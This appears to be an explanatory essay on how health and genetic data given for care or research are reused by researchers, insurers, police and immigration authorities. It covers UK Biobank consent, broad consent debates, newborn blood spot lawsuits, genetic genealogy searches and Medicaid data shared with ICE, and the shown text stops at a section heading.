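# How health and genetic data given for public benefit are reused, and what that means for governing AI training data

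## What people agree to when they give health data

UK Biobank is a British charity that holds blood samples, genetic data and health records from half a million volunteers and supplies them to medical researchers. Its *Information Leaflet* (2010) told people deciding whether to join that only researchers with scientific and ethics approval for their planned work would have access. *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* (Inoue, 2026) describes reports that emerged in April 2026 of overseas commercial platforms listing de-identified data about the volunteers.

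People give blood, DNA and medical details for many reasons, including treatment, research, insurance and curiosity about their ancestors. Police, immigration authorities, companies and AI developers have later used some of this material for their own purposes. This is called secondary use, which means any use of data for a purpose other than the one that first justified collecting them. A blood test's primary use is to care for the patient. A researcher who later examines thousands of such tests for early signs of liver cancer is making secondary use of them, and so is a detective who searches them for a suspect. Data protection law, especially in Europe, tries to restrict secondary use through purpose limitation, the principle that whoever collects data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. The custodian, the body that holds a dataset and decides who may use it, is usually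 the first to judge whether a new purpose is compatible.

### Five ways in

Among people who give health data, research volunteers hear the most about what will follow and can refuse most easily. UK Biobank found people aged 40 to 69 through National Health Service (NHS) records and invited them to a visit of two to three hours. Those who declined lost nothing. Everyone who joined had to give a blood sample and long-term access to their medical records, and could not permit some types of research while refusing others. Our Future Health, a newer British study, asks for a similar commitment. Its *Participant information* (2024) tells volunteers that the study will keep gathering information from their health records throughout their lives. In both cases the organisation running the study is the custodian.

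Patients in routine care have less to decide. Someone who gives blood at a clinic wants a diagnosis, and the clinic has to keep a record to treat them. A privacy notice usually describes later uses of the data. Patients receive it without having to agree to anything, though some health systems, including England's, let them opt out of certain uses. The hospital, the practice or the health service becomes the custodian of the data. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, noted in 2025 that asking every patient again before every reuse may be impossible or impractical. It added that Australia, Finland, France, Germany and the United Kingdom have laws that allow use in the public interest without consent, under heightened privacy safeguards.

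Most US states require newborn screening, usually with an exemption for parents who object on religious or other grounds; in Britain parents may decline. In the first days of life, a midwife or nurse pricks the baby's heel and blots the blood onto a card, and a laboratory tests it for rare diseases that respond to early treatment. Parents hear about the diseases, but many have heard little about the residual blood spot, the dried blood left on the card, which contains the child's DNA and which a state health department may keep for years. Caulfield and Murdoch (2017), in *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, report that five parents in Texas sued over the failure to obtain consent, and that under a 2010 settlement the state's health department had to destroy more than 5 million samples. Such lawsuits can also weaken parents' trust in the screening itself, and *The view of Hong Kong parents on secondary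 use of dried blood* gives this risk as a reason to find out what parents think before setting policy.

People who buy a consumer DNA test mail saliva to a company, accept its terms and privacy policy, and get back a report on their ancestry or health. The company becomes the custodian of their data. People can refuse by not buying the test, and some companies ask separately about research. But the buyer's relatives, who share much of the same DNA, sign nothing. *A decade of research on genetic privacy* reports that the number of companies has grown into the hundreds, each with its own policy. Buying an ancestry test is also far from consenting to police searches, as one proposal in *Recreational Genetic Databases, Artificial Intelligence, and Forensic Genetics* (2026) illustrates. It calls for separate forensic databases that people would join voluntarily, after being told that the purpose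 is forensic.

Unlike volunteers, people who enrol in public health insurance are under economic pressure to hand over their data, because they can refuse only by going without cover. Applicants to Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, give a state agency their address, income and citizenship or immigration status, which the agency needs to decide who qualifies. The state agency and the federal agency above it become custodians of this data, and their files grow with every bill that a doctor submits. Researchers may not need the members' consent to study the programme. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), an institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that vets research on people in the United States, may waive consent for a study of a public benefit programme if state or local officials run or approve the study and it could not practicably go ahead without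 the waiver.

### One record, four versions

Whatever the route, custodians tend to answer worries about reuse by pointing out that they have removed the names. How much protection that gives depends on what information remains. Here are four versions of one invented patient's record.

| Version | What a researcher would see |
|---|---|
| Identified | Ann Marlow, patient number 4471902, born 14 March 1958, 6 Mill Lane, Stockport; type 2 diabetes diagnosed 9 June 2014; cholesterol 250 mg per 100 ml |
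| De-identified | Woman, born 14 March 1958, Stockport; type 2 diabetes diagnosed 9 June 2014; cholesterol 250 mg per 100 ml |
| Pseudonymised | Participant 83014, woman, born 1958; type 2 diabetes diagnosed 2014; cholesterol 250 mg per 100 ml (the custodian keeps a separate key linking 83014 to Ann Marlow) |
| Anonymous | Woman, aged 65–69, cholesterol above 240 mg per 100 ml |

A colleague who knows Ann Marlow's birthday and remembers when she fell ill could recognise her in the de-identified version. The pseudonymised version replaces her name with a code, but whoever holds the key can turn the code back into her name, so European data protection law still treats the data as personal in the key-holder's hands. Anonymous data, which nobody can reasonably link to a person, fall outside most data protection law.

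Hansson (2008), in *Ethics and biobanks*, describes more precise terms that drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States adopted for samples. A single code links a sample directly to the donor, a double code needs a second code to make the link, and a sample counts as anonymised once someone has destroyed the key. Hansson explains that biobanks rarely destroy the key because their value lies in tying genes to medical histories and going back for updates, and both require it. UK Biobank told volunteers in its leaflet that researchers would use their data "in an anonymised form", but also that it would follow their medical records for many years, which it could do only by keeping the link. In the regulators' terms, the data are coded. Researchers do not get the key, but a long enough stretch of DNA is itself close to being an identifier.

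### Why biobanks stopped asking each time

A biobank is an organised store of biological samples and associated data kept for research. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (Neamțu, Barna and colleagues, 2026) classes UK Biobank as a population biobank, a type that recruits broadly, unlike hospital collections, which are built up in the course of care. Before biobanks became a subject of ethical debate in the 1990s, research on people normally used study-specific consent, in which the researcher described one study and its risks, and the person agreed to that study or declined.

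*Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) explains why asking people to consent to each new study suits biobanks badly. Samples last for years or decades and may be used in dozens or hundreds of new projects a year, most of which nobody had thought of when people gave the samples. For a biobank of UK Biobank's size, a hundred studies a year would mean 50 million requests. Sending them would take money from research. The people who didn't answer would probably not be a random selection, so the results would be biased. Those who did answer might tire of the requests and start agreeing without reading them.

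US law created the same difficulty for researchers. The Congressional Research Service (2018) explained that if the original consent did not cover a new study, researchers had to find the participants again and ask for consent, persuade an IRB to waive it, or remove the identifiers from the data.

The solution was broad consent, in which people agree once to a wide class of future uses, such as health research, whose details are not yet known. It is narrower than blanket consent, which sets no restrictions; *‘It is an entrustment’* places it between blanket consent and consent to a defined study. An ethics committee normally checks each new project against the terms. The argument from cost has since weakened because, as Caulfield and Murdoch point out, electronic tools now let biobanks stay in touch with donors cheaply. Dynamic consent builds on such tools to tell contributors about new uses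 and let them change their choices. Cheaper contact doesn't solve the other two problems, though, and people can ignore an app as easily as a letter.

### What volunteers signed

UK Biobank's one-page *Consent Form* (2006) contains seven statements, which volunteers read on a touch-screen, pressing "I agree" to each before signing. In one, they permit access to their medical and other health-related records, and long-term storage and use of the information "for health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)". In another, they donate blood and urine samples for the same storage and use, and "relinquish all rights to these samples". They accept that they will not profit financially, for example "if research leads to commercial development of a new treatment". They are "free to withdraw at any time without giving any reason".

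UK Biobank described who the researchers could be in the leaflet, but not on the form. It wrote that they could include people working abroad and in "commercial companies looking for new treatments". Participants also transfer property rights in their data as well as their samples, a term that appears in the leaflet but not on the form. Insurers and employers would not receive any individual's information, and police, security services, relatives and lawyers would have no access "unless forced to do so by the courts".

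UK Biobank offered participants three levels of withdrawal. Under "no further contact", it stops writing to the person but goes on collecting their records. Under "no further access", it stops collecting records but continues to use those it already has. Under "no further use", it destroys the samples, as far as it can trace them, and withholds the data from researchers, though it cannot remove the data from analyses already done. According to the leaflet, UK Biobank would keep the withdrawn information for audit, but its current website tells participants that it will destroy all of it.

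The meaning of "health-related" has since been openly disputed. The Guardian's *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms* (2023) reported that, until February 2006, UK Biobank's website had assured the public that insurance companies would not get even anonymised data. UK Biobank answered that the promise predated formal recruitment and that those who enrolled had received revised information. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, called the story extremely misleading, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers’ knowledge* (2023). Barn (2025) sides with the critics in *Consent and its discontents*, arguing that the documents obscured the full range of lawful uses by describing research in terms of disease and treatment, and that some approved projects, including studies by insurers and consumer DNA companies, broke the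 terms of consent. The dispute is partly about whether a record with the name removed is still an "individual's information". UK Biobank's position depends on it not being so, though an ordinary reader of the leaflet in 2010 could easily have thought it was.

The United States wrote broad consent into the Common Rule, its regulation for federally supported research on people. *Understanding Broad Consent* (Maloy and Bass, 2020) says it took effect in January 2019 and describes it as a third option alongside study-specific consent and a waiver. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, people must receive a general description of the types of research, with enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the research that follows. They must also be told what material might be used and shared, what kinds of institution might use it, and for how long, which can be indefinitely.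 Unless they will be told about individual studies, the form must state that they won't be and warn that they might have refused some of those studies. Nothing on UK Biobank's form is as frank. The rule also forbids wording that waives or appears to waive a person's legal rights, so UK Biobank's phrase "relinquish all rights" would be hard to reconcile with it.

If someone declines broad consent, an IRB cannot waive consent for later research on their identifiable material. But once researchers have removed the identifiers, they can use the material in new studies without asking again. Ordinary American consent forms must disclose this if it might happen.

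### Is it informed?

The philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason objected to broad consent in a passage that Hansson quotes: "The more general the consent is, the less informed it becomes." On this view, informed consent requires knowing the aims and methods of a particular study. People who sign a broad consent form cannot know these for research that does not yet exist, so their agreement is not informed consent.

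Hansson replies that this assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is what information matters. If the risks and benefits are much the same across many studies, a general description of them tells donors what they need to know. Mikkelsen and colleagues make the best case for this reply. They argue that study-specific consent developed in response to physical dangers, which differ from trial to trial. Once a sample is stored, the physical danger is over, and the remaining risks are a leak or research that offends the donor's values. Both depend mainly on how the biobank governs itself. This argument is persuasive for leaks, since the risk of hacking doesn't depend on which study a file belongs to, but it is weaker for values. A donor who would never knowingly help an insurer price its policies needs to be told about that project, and a description of the access committee is a poor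 substitute. Mikkelsen and colleagues concede this weakness and defend broad consent only when it is combined with strong ethical review and continuing communication.

Others argue that donors consent to a system of governance rather than to research itself, the position Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord take in *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance* (2015). *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes the donor as trusting a governing group and handing it control, which can still respect autonomy if the donor has deliberated about the choice. In *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (2019), Mark Sheehan and colleagues add that people routinely let others make decisions that affect them, and call the belief that only specific consent is valid a fallacy. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (2022) also records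 an argument from liberty that, because nobody has to take part, it is paternalistic to forbid a form of consent that some people find acceptable.

In *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?* (2009), Bjørn Hofmann found the case for broad consent unpersuasive. Hofmann argued that the usual conditions (safe handling, a right to withdraw and ethical review) are either too strict to allow any research or fail to address the important problems, and that broad consent can hide those problems. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (2025) lists another objection, that donors' values may change over the decades that a sample lasts.

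Surveys suggest that support for blanket consent is limited and depends partly on who will use the data. Caulfield and Murdoch cite a 2016 US study in which nearly 44% of a representative sample found blanket consent unacceptable. That figure may overstate resistance to a scheme with limits and review. In another finding from the same year, 68% would give blanket consent, but only 55% would do so if companies might use their samples to develop patents and earn profits. The prospect of commercial use therefore changed the answer for about one person in eight.

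The governance view also depends on how far the governors' power extends. Hansson insists that broad consent covers biomedical research but not forensic use, investigations of parenthood or use by immigration authorities, which other rules must handle. That is surely right about what donors agreed to, but a consent form binds only the biobank, not a court that orders disclosure, as UK Biobank admitted in its leaflet. The argument also applies only to donors who chose to trust someone. A parent in a state with mandatory screening made no such choice, and neither did a Medicaid applicant who needed a doctor.

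## Police use of newborn blood samples and genealogy databases

New Jersey tests the blood of every baby born in the state unless a parent objects on religious grounds, and nobody has to tell parents they may object. In *Lovaglio v. Baston* (2025), a lawsuit by parents against state health officials, federal judge Georgette Castner described what happens to the blood, taking the parents' account as true, as courts must at that stage of a case.

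Hospital staff prick a newborn's heel within 48 hours of birth and send a card of blood to New Jersey's state laboratory. The laboratory tests it for about 60 disorders and sends the hospital the results within a week or two. It keeps the leftover blood for 14 days and then moves it to storage. When the parents sued in 2023, the storage period was 23 years. No statute required the state to keep or destroy the blood, and the parents said nobody had told them it was stored.

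### The 2021 subpoena

The New Jersey State Police turned to this store after reopening a sexual assault case from 1996. The fullest account is the *Verified Complaint* (2022), a court filing by the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. Genetic evidence had narrowed the suspects to three brothers and their male children. Detectives needed a warrant to swab a suspect's cheek. A judge issues one only on probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the search will produce evidence of a crime, and according to the public defender the police didn't have it.

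In August 2021 the police instead served a grand jury subpoena on the screening laboratory. Such a subpoena orders someone to hand over evidence, and prosecutors can obtain one without showing probable cause. The police asked for and received blood taken in June 2012 from a newborn boy, who was about nine years old by the time of the subpoena.

The police had the boy's DNA sequenced and compared it with the DNA from the crime scene. A child shares half of his DNA with his father but only about a quarter with an uncle, so a child's sample can distinguish between brothers. The result indicated that the boy was the son of the man who had left the DNA in 1996. Police cited this result in their warrant application, swabbed the father's cheek and charged him.

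New Jersey's screening law did little to stop police from obtaining the samples. It makes information from the programme confidential "except as provided by law", which leaves room for a subpoena. *Newborn Screening Programs*, a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, points out that the law doesn't mention keeping the dried blood at all.

The public defender's office learned of the case in early 2022 and asked the health department for every police subpoena to the laboratory since 2017, with names redacted, and offered to accept a simple list instead. The department refused, saying that grand jury records are confidential. That July the office and a news site, the New Jersey Monitor, sued, alleging that the laboratory had become "a warrantless DNA collection facility". A judge ordered the records released in January 2023, News From The States reported. They showed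 that four law enforcement agencies had sought samples in five cases, a small number compared with the millions of stored cards.

### New rules and a failed lawsuit

In June 2024, New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, issued a directive on police access to newborn blood samples. *Investigatory Use of Documentary Records and Physical Blood Samples* (Platkin, 2024) limits access to "genuinely exceptional circumstances". Police must get written approval from the director of the state's Division of Criminal Justice and explain why less intrusive methods would not be enough. They also need legal authorization, but not always a search warrant. According to Notice & Comment, a subpoena from a municipal judge can be enough, as can an administrative subpoena if police are trying to identify a missing person or a body. A later attorney general could repeal the directive, and parents cannot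 go to court to enforce it.

On the same day, the New Jersey Department of Health shortened the time it keeps blood samples. Under its *Change to Newborn Screening Program Dried Blood Spots Retention Policy*, which applies from November 2024, the department keeps samples for two years by default and for ten if they test positive for a disorder. Parents can ask the department to destroy a sample sooner or keep it longer. By May 2025, the department had destroyed 1,014 of its 1,600 boxes of older samples.

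The shorter retention period probably protects families better than the directive does, because police cannot subpoena a sample that no longer exists. If the two-year rule had applied in 2012, the boy's card would normally have been destroyed by the summer of 2014, seven years before the State Police asked for it.

The parents in *Lovaglio v. Baston* wanted more than this, and asked the court to make the state obtain consent, return the blood or destroy it. Their lawyers were from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian legal group. Their decision to challenge only the storage of the blood, and not the disclosures to police, affected the result.

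In August 2025 Castner agreed that the parents had standing (the right to sue over an injury of their own) because the state was holding their children's blood without their consent. The judge also found that the new policy had not settled the dispute, since the department could reverse it, but dismissed both constitutional claims. The parents had relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects their right to direct their children's upbringing and medical care. Castner held that storing a blood card is not medical care, and declined to extend the broader parental right to cover it.

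The children's claim rested on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The government seizes property when it meaningfully interferes with someone's possessory interest, a legally recognised claim to hold the thing. Judge Castner found that the families had cited no law giving a child such an interest in dried blood. New Jersey's genetic privacy statute requires consent but exempts newborn screening, and she counted that exemption against the families.

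The families amended their claims in October 2025. The Institute for Justice (2025) argued that a child's blood belongs to the child, even after the state orders it taken. Castner dismissed the amended claims on 30 October 2026. The Dispute Index's *New Jersey defends blood-sample retention; parents demand consent* (2026) reports that the judge also found that the families had no standing to challenge the use or possible sharing of the samples. A state manager had sworn that the laboratory had used these children's blood only for screening and was still keeping it because the families had asked for that during the lawsuit. The parents plan to appeal, according to the Institute for Justice's *Court Dismisses New Jersey Parents’ Lawsuit Challenging Retention of Baby Blood* (2026).

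### Michigan's victory on appeal

Castner relied heavily on a Michigan case, *Kanuszewski*, which the parents had at first won. Michigan keeps newborn samples for research and, as Courthouse News reported, has asked parents for permission since 2010. Four parents sued in 2018. After a five-day trial, federal district judge Thomas Ludington ruled in 2023 that the storage and later uses were unconstitutional. He noted that the state's research programme had approved every request in 11 years and had no known record of how many samples it had sent out. The parents' lawyer told the New Jersey Monitor that this was the first such ruling in the country, and that Michigan was one of the few states that at least tried to get consent (News From The States, *Parents score victory in federal civil rights battle over baby blood spots*).

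In June 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, reversed the decision 3-0 and found nothing unconstitutional in the state's handling of the samples, as the Associated Press' *Michigan wins appeal in legal challenge to how it handles extra blood* (2025) reported. According to Notice & Comment, the court reasoned that keeping a card is not a search under the Fourth Amendment because nobody is trying to find anything out, and that sending it to a private researcher is not a search because the government learns nothing from the test. It found no seizure because the parents had never shown a possessory interest. The court also rejected the parents' claim to direct their children's medical care. It held that research, quality control and the identification of victims are not care for the child who gave the blood, and wrote that "we cannot elevate every concern to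 a 'fundamental right.'"

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 23 March 2026. By August, the remaining dispute was over the parents' request for $372,400 in legal fees, which Michigan called excessive, according to Law360's *Mich. Fights Atty Fee Demand in Newborn Blood Spot Lawsuit*.

Neither ruling decides whether police may do what they did in New Jersey. The Sixth Circuit's argument about searches depends on the government not reading the DNA, and the State Police read it. Notice & Comment argues that a reasonable expectation of privacy should be enough to challenge a seizure, as it already is for a search, without proof of anything like ownership. That seems the better approach for blood, since families fear that someone will learn what is in it. It might not help the father, though, because the blood was his son's. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a defendant usually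 cannot object to a search of somebody else.

### Keep, ask or destroy

New Jersey says it keeps samples to recheck a baby's result, control quality, and develop new tests. The parents replied that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already supplies laboratories with artificial samples for quality control, and that the state could ask for consent before the birth. They also pointed to Virginia, which lets parents take a sample home.

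The reply is strong on routine quality control but weaker on new tests. Suppose a disease that nobody yet screens for affects one baby in 50,000. New Jersey has about 100,000 births a year, so about two affected babies are born there each year. If the state kept samples for 23 years, it would have about 46 from affected babies. If it kept them for two years, it would have about four. To find out whether its new test would have detected the disease at birth, a laboratory needs as many of these samples as it can get. It will have even fewer if parents have to opt in, particularly if tired new parents leave the form blank.

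But none of this requires giving police access. A state could keep samples for decades for laboratory work and ban every other use by law. Few parents would then have to choose between better screening and keeping their child's DNA out of a criminal investigation. In California, by contrast, the journalist Krystal Knapp reported that researchers can buy samples for approved studies and police can get them with a court order.

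Some states that lost parents' trust also lost their stored samples. Texas destroyed about 5.3 million under the settlement described earlier, which covered everything the state had received before 27 May 2009. The New Jersey plaintiffs cite Texas as a warning because it had passed newborn blood to the Pentagon for a DNA registry. A 2014 settlement led Minnesota to destroy 1.1 million samples, according to the Institute for Justice (2024), and in 2022 Michigan agreed to destroy 3 million. Researchers who had done nothing wrong lost the use of all these samples. After the settlement in Minnesota, the legislature changed the law in 2014 so that the state could keep new samples unless parents objected.

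Sweden has kept a dried blood sample from almost everyone born there since 1975. In September 2003, a man stabbed the foreign minister, Anna Lindh, in a Stockholm department store, and she died the next day. Police suspected Mijailo Mijailović, obtained his newborn blood sample, and matched it to DNA from the attack. He was later convicted of her murder.

Swedish investigators tested the blood of a man they already suspected, whereas the New Jersey police tested a child's blood to investigate the father. The Swedish handover was still controversial, because the biobank law of the time allowed only listed medical uses of the collection, not criminal investigation. Parliament made a temporary exception after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami so that samples could help identify the dead. Although the police's use of the suspect's sample was a celebrated success, Sweden did not open the collection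 to criminal investigations. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the law prevented investigators from seizing a newborn sample, and the act that replaced the law in 2023 again tied the collection to medical purposes.

### How genealogy finds a suspect

Police can use stored newborn blood samples only if they know whose sample to request. When they don't have a name, they can use investigative genetic genealogy, which identifies an unknown person by finding genetic relatives in a database and building a family tree. The method became famous in April 2018, when California police arrested Joseph DeAngelo, a former policeman known as the Golden State Killer, for murders and rapes in the 1970s and 1980s.

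1. **A genome-wide profile.** Police DNA databases in the United States compare about 20 markers, which can identify a person but reveal little about distant relatives. For genealogy, a laboratory reads hundreds of thousands of points across the genome from the crime-scene sample. The result is a file much like the one a customer gets from an ancestry test.

2. **Shared segments.** Investigators upload the file to a genealogy site, whose software compares it with other users' files and looks for long matching stretches of DNA. Relatives inherit these from a common ancestor, and the closer the relationship, the more they share. Geneticists measure the total in centimorgans. A parent and child share about 3,400, first cousins about 850 and third cousins, where they share any, about 70. The ranges overlap, so a total suggests several possible relationships.

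3. **A family tree.** A genealogist takes the best matches and traces their ancestors through birth, marriage and death records. For a third cousin this means going back to great-great-grandparents and then forward again through all their descendants, who may number in the hundreds. A match from the other side of the suspect's family helps a great deal, because the suspect must descend from both lines. Sex, age and where people lived at the time shorten the list.

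4. **Confirmation.** Police collect DNA from the remaining candidate, with a warrant or from something thrown away, such as a cup. The laboratory then compares the ordinary 20 or so markers with the crime-scene sample. This comparison is the evidence for the trial. The family tree only told police whom to test.

### How big the database has to be

The database can be small because each person has so many cousins. Suppose that someone has *n* relatives close enough to detect, and that a share *p* of the population is in the database. The chance that any one relative is missing from it is 1 − *p*. If relatives join independently of one another, the chance that all of them are missing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one match is:

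1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In a country with fairly small families, 200 is a reasonable figure for the number of cousins a person has out to the third degree. With that number, the formula gives these results.

| Share of the population in the database | Average number of matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 63% |
| 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 2% | 4 | 98% |

Relatives do not join independently. A woman who enjoys her ancestry results may buy kits for her brothers, so some families appear several times and others never. Testing is also more common in some ethnic groups than in others. Suppose half the population has 1% coverage, the other half has none, and the two halves are unrelated. Average coverage is still 0.5%, but the chance of a match for a randomly chosen person falls from 63% to about 43%, the average of 87% in the covered half and zero in the other.

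Yaniv Erlich and colleagues tested the idea in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018), using 1.28 million profiles from MyHeritage, a genealogy company where Erlich was then chief science officer. About 60% of searches for people of European descent found a third cousin or closer relative. Their model predicted that a database covering 2% of a population would provide a third-cousin match for nearly everyone in that population. The simple formula comes close to both results. However, a genealogist can spend months working from a single third-cousin match and still not identify the person.

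Someone who never takes a test can therefore still be found through cousins who did. Under the formula, a person's refusal to join does not change their own chance of being found, because only their relatives' choices affect it.

### How the sites' rules held up

Most investigators began with GEDmatch, a free site where people upload results from testing companies to find more relatives. After DeAngelo's arrest, GEDmatch told users that police could search the site in cases of murder and sexual assault. It then let police in Utah use the site to investigate an assault outside those terms. Users complained, and in May 2019 GEDmatch excluded everyone from police searches unless they opted in.

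Kashmir Hill and Heather Murphy reported in *The New York Times* that November that 185,000 of the site's 1.3 million users had done so. If all of them lived in the United States and each suspect had 200 detectable relatives, then by the formula, asking for consent reduced the chance of a match from about 55% to 11%, at least for a time.

Hill and Murphy also reported that in July 2019 a Florida judge gave an Orlando detective a warrant to search the whole GEDmatch database, including people who had not opted in to police searches. GEDmatch complied within a day. The warrant overrode the opt-in rule, which was only a term of service. In 2023 *The Intercept* reported that genealogists working with police had used a weakness in the site to see, without a warrant, relatives who had chosen to stay out of such searches.

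FamilyTreeDNA, a testing company in Texas, was working with the FBI before its customers found out in early 2019. It now includes customers in police searches unless they opt out, though it excluded Europeans by default. MyHeritage forbids police searches without a court order, but Paige St. John reported in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2020 that investigators had already evaded that ban in the case that made the method famous, searching MyHeritage without the company's knowledge to find DeAngelo.

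The FBI later did much the same. In November 2022 a man killed four University of Idaho students and left a knife sheath with his DNA on it. A private laboratory found only distant relatives in the databases open to police. The FBI took over and searched GEDmatch and MyHeritage in ways their terms did not permit, despite a 2019 Justice Department policy that told investigators to use only services that warn customers about police searches. The search led to Bryan Kohberger, who pleaded guilty in July 2025 and received four life sentences. The policy gives defendants no rights, and the public learned of the breach only because Kohberger's lawyers challenged the evidence.

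In 2025 Ancestry, the largest consumer DNA testing company, changed its terms to bar the use of its services for law enforcement. It had long refused police searches of its DNA database, but the new terms also cover the historical records and customers' family trees that genealogists use to work out how two matches are related. Like the older bans, this one works only if investigators obey it or the company notices when they don't.

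### What police gained and whom they searched

The method has helped solve hundreds of cases, many of them decades old, and identify unknown bodies. In 2020, DeAngelo pleaded guilty to 13 murders. In Linköping, Sweden, a man stabbed an eight-year-old boy and a 56-year-old woman to death in 2004. Police tested the DNA of more than 6,000 people but didn't find him until 2020, after a genealogist built the family trees.

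The Angie Dodge case is both the best argument for police searches of genealogy databases and a good argument against them. In 1996 a man raped and murdered Dodge in Idaho Falls. Christopher Tapp confessed under long interrogation and spent about 20 years in prison, although his DNA did not match the killer's. In 2014 police compared the killer's Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, with a DNA collection that a non-profit genealogy foundation had gathered from volunteers and Ancestry had since bought. They found a near match and obtained a court order for the donor's name. They then suspected the donor's son, a New Orleans filmmaker named Michael Usry, until a DNA test cleared him about a month later. In 2019 a genome-wide search led police to the killer, Brian Dripps, and a court exonerated Tapp.

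Usry's father had given DNA to a family history project, but Usry himself had given nothing to any database, and neither could have expected the donation to lead to a police investigation. A month under suspicion is a much smaller harm than 20 years of wrongful imprisonment, and it is hard to regret the later search. The earlier search used a weaker technique than genome-wide matching, which makes such mistakes less likely but also brings many more relatives into each search, most of whom will never hear about it.

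American courts have given those relatives little protection. Prosecutors argue that a suspect abandons any privacy in DNA left at a crime scene, and that people who upload their own profiles have chosen to share them. The judge in Kohberger's case accepted the first argument in February 2025 and refused to exclude the evidence. Defence lawyers reply that a person who leaves a few cells behind has not chosen to reveal their ancestry and health risks. They cite *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for records of a person's past phone locations, even though a phone company holds them. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), its main ruling on police DNA, the Court allowed police to swab people arrested for serious crimes, partly because the few markers tested did not reveal medical traits. A genome-wide profile can reveal those traits,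 which makes the ruling less useful to prosecutors in genealogy cases.

Since July 2025, Swedish law has allowed police to search genealogy databases when investigating the gravest crimes, such as murder and aggravated rape. Parliament debated this limit and set it in law, so a company cannot change it by rewriting its terms. Police still depend on private sites to give them access, however, and on customers in Sweden or abroad to opt in to police searches.

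## Medical, insurance and contact-tracing records used by the state

A government agency that wants records from another agency can usually get them without relying on private companies and their customers, as Swedish detectives do when they search genealogy sites. It needs a law that lets it demand the data, an agreement on what the other agency will send, and access to a database that officials built for another purpose, such as paying doctors' bills.

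The US Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 requires federal agencies to give the immigration authorities, on request, any information they hold on the identity and location of foreigners in the country. Congress created Medicaid 13 years later. People who enrolled had little reason to worry about the older law, because the government told them it would not use their data that way.

### What the government told Medicaid members

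From at least 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, had a policy of not using health coverage data to find them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, made its own promises online. *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, quotes one: "We won't use any immigration status you share with us for immigration enforcement purposes."

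Undocumented immigrants cannot enrol in Medicaid, but it pays hospitals for treating some of them in emergencies. States report those payments to CMS, along with payments for everyone else, and the records go into a database called T-MSIS, which covers more than 78 million people.

According to the Economic Policy Institute, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services told the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services on 10 June 2025 to send personal information on millions of people to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. The Associated Press revealed the transfer four days later. The files came from California, Illinois, Washington state and Washington, DC, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services provide DHS with personal information*.

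CMS and ICE signed a formal agreement on 9 July that gave selected ICE employees access to T-MSIS for renewable two-month periods. They could look up names, addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers, ethnicity and race. The agreement also mentioned bank details and internet addresses. KFF points out that it did not limit ICE to noncitizens' records. California's Medicaid agency, DHCS, says the agreement lasts 14 months, ending on 9 September 2026.

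### Two rulings on the same policy

Twenty states sued in July 2025, and on 12 August Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco barred the health department from sharing their Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, and Homeland Security from using the data it already had. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he found that the agencies had reversed a policy that patients, doctors and states relied on, and had not thought the change through as federal administrative law requires. They had not weighed the damage to Medicaid or asked whether ICE needed more than addresses. Chhabria saw nothing "categorically unlawful" in the sharing itself.

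In a footnote, Chhabria added that CMS might never have had the power to keep its promise if Homeland Security wanted the data. Medicaid members could not have known this from reading the website.

ICE then set out its reasons in an October memo, which gave "little to no weight" to the reliance of people living in the country unlawfully, and CMS adopted the same analysis in November. The government mainly argued that the 1952 provision says information "shall be made available", and that a separate statute gives Homeland Security access to other agencies' records. It added that immigrants must generally report their addresses to Homeland Security, so ICE would only be getting what it already had a right to know. The states replied that one agency's power to ask for data does not give another the power to hand them over, and that several privacy laws forbade the disclosure.

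Chhabria sided with the government on basic details. In the court's second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued on 29 December, he reasoned that a right to request data would mean nothing if the other agency could refuse. He called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but thought they were good enough to pass a legal test that defers heavily to the government.

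He rejected the rest of the policy as "totally unclear". Nobody could tell from it whether ICE might get medical records or information about citizens. Government lawyers had told him at a hearing that the ICE memo covered only people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. But they later wrote that the memo did not rule out obtaining citizens' data.

By then Kentucky and Wisconsin had joined the lawsuit, so the new order protected 22 states. CMS could share those states' data only about people living in the country unlawfully, and only their citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. If CMS could not separate those details from information about anyone else, it could not share them.

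The order did not protect people in the other 28 states. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, by May 2026 at least five of these states (North Carolina, Indiana, Louisiana, Montana and Wyoming) had gone further than the federal government asked by passing laws that required their health agencies to report Medicaid recipients whose immigration status was in question.

### Why HIPAA did not prevent it

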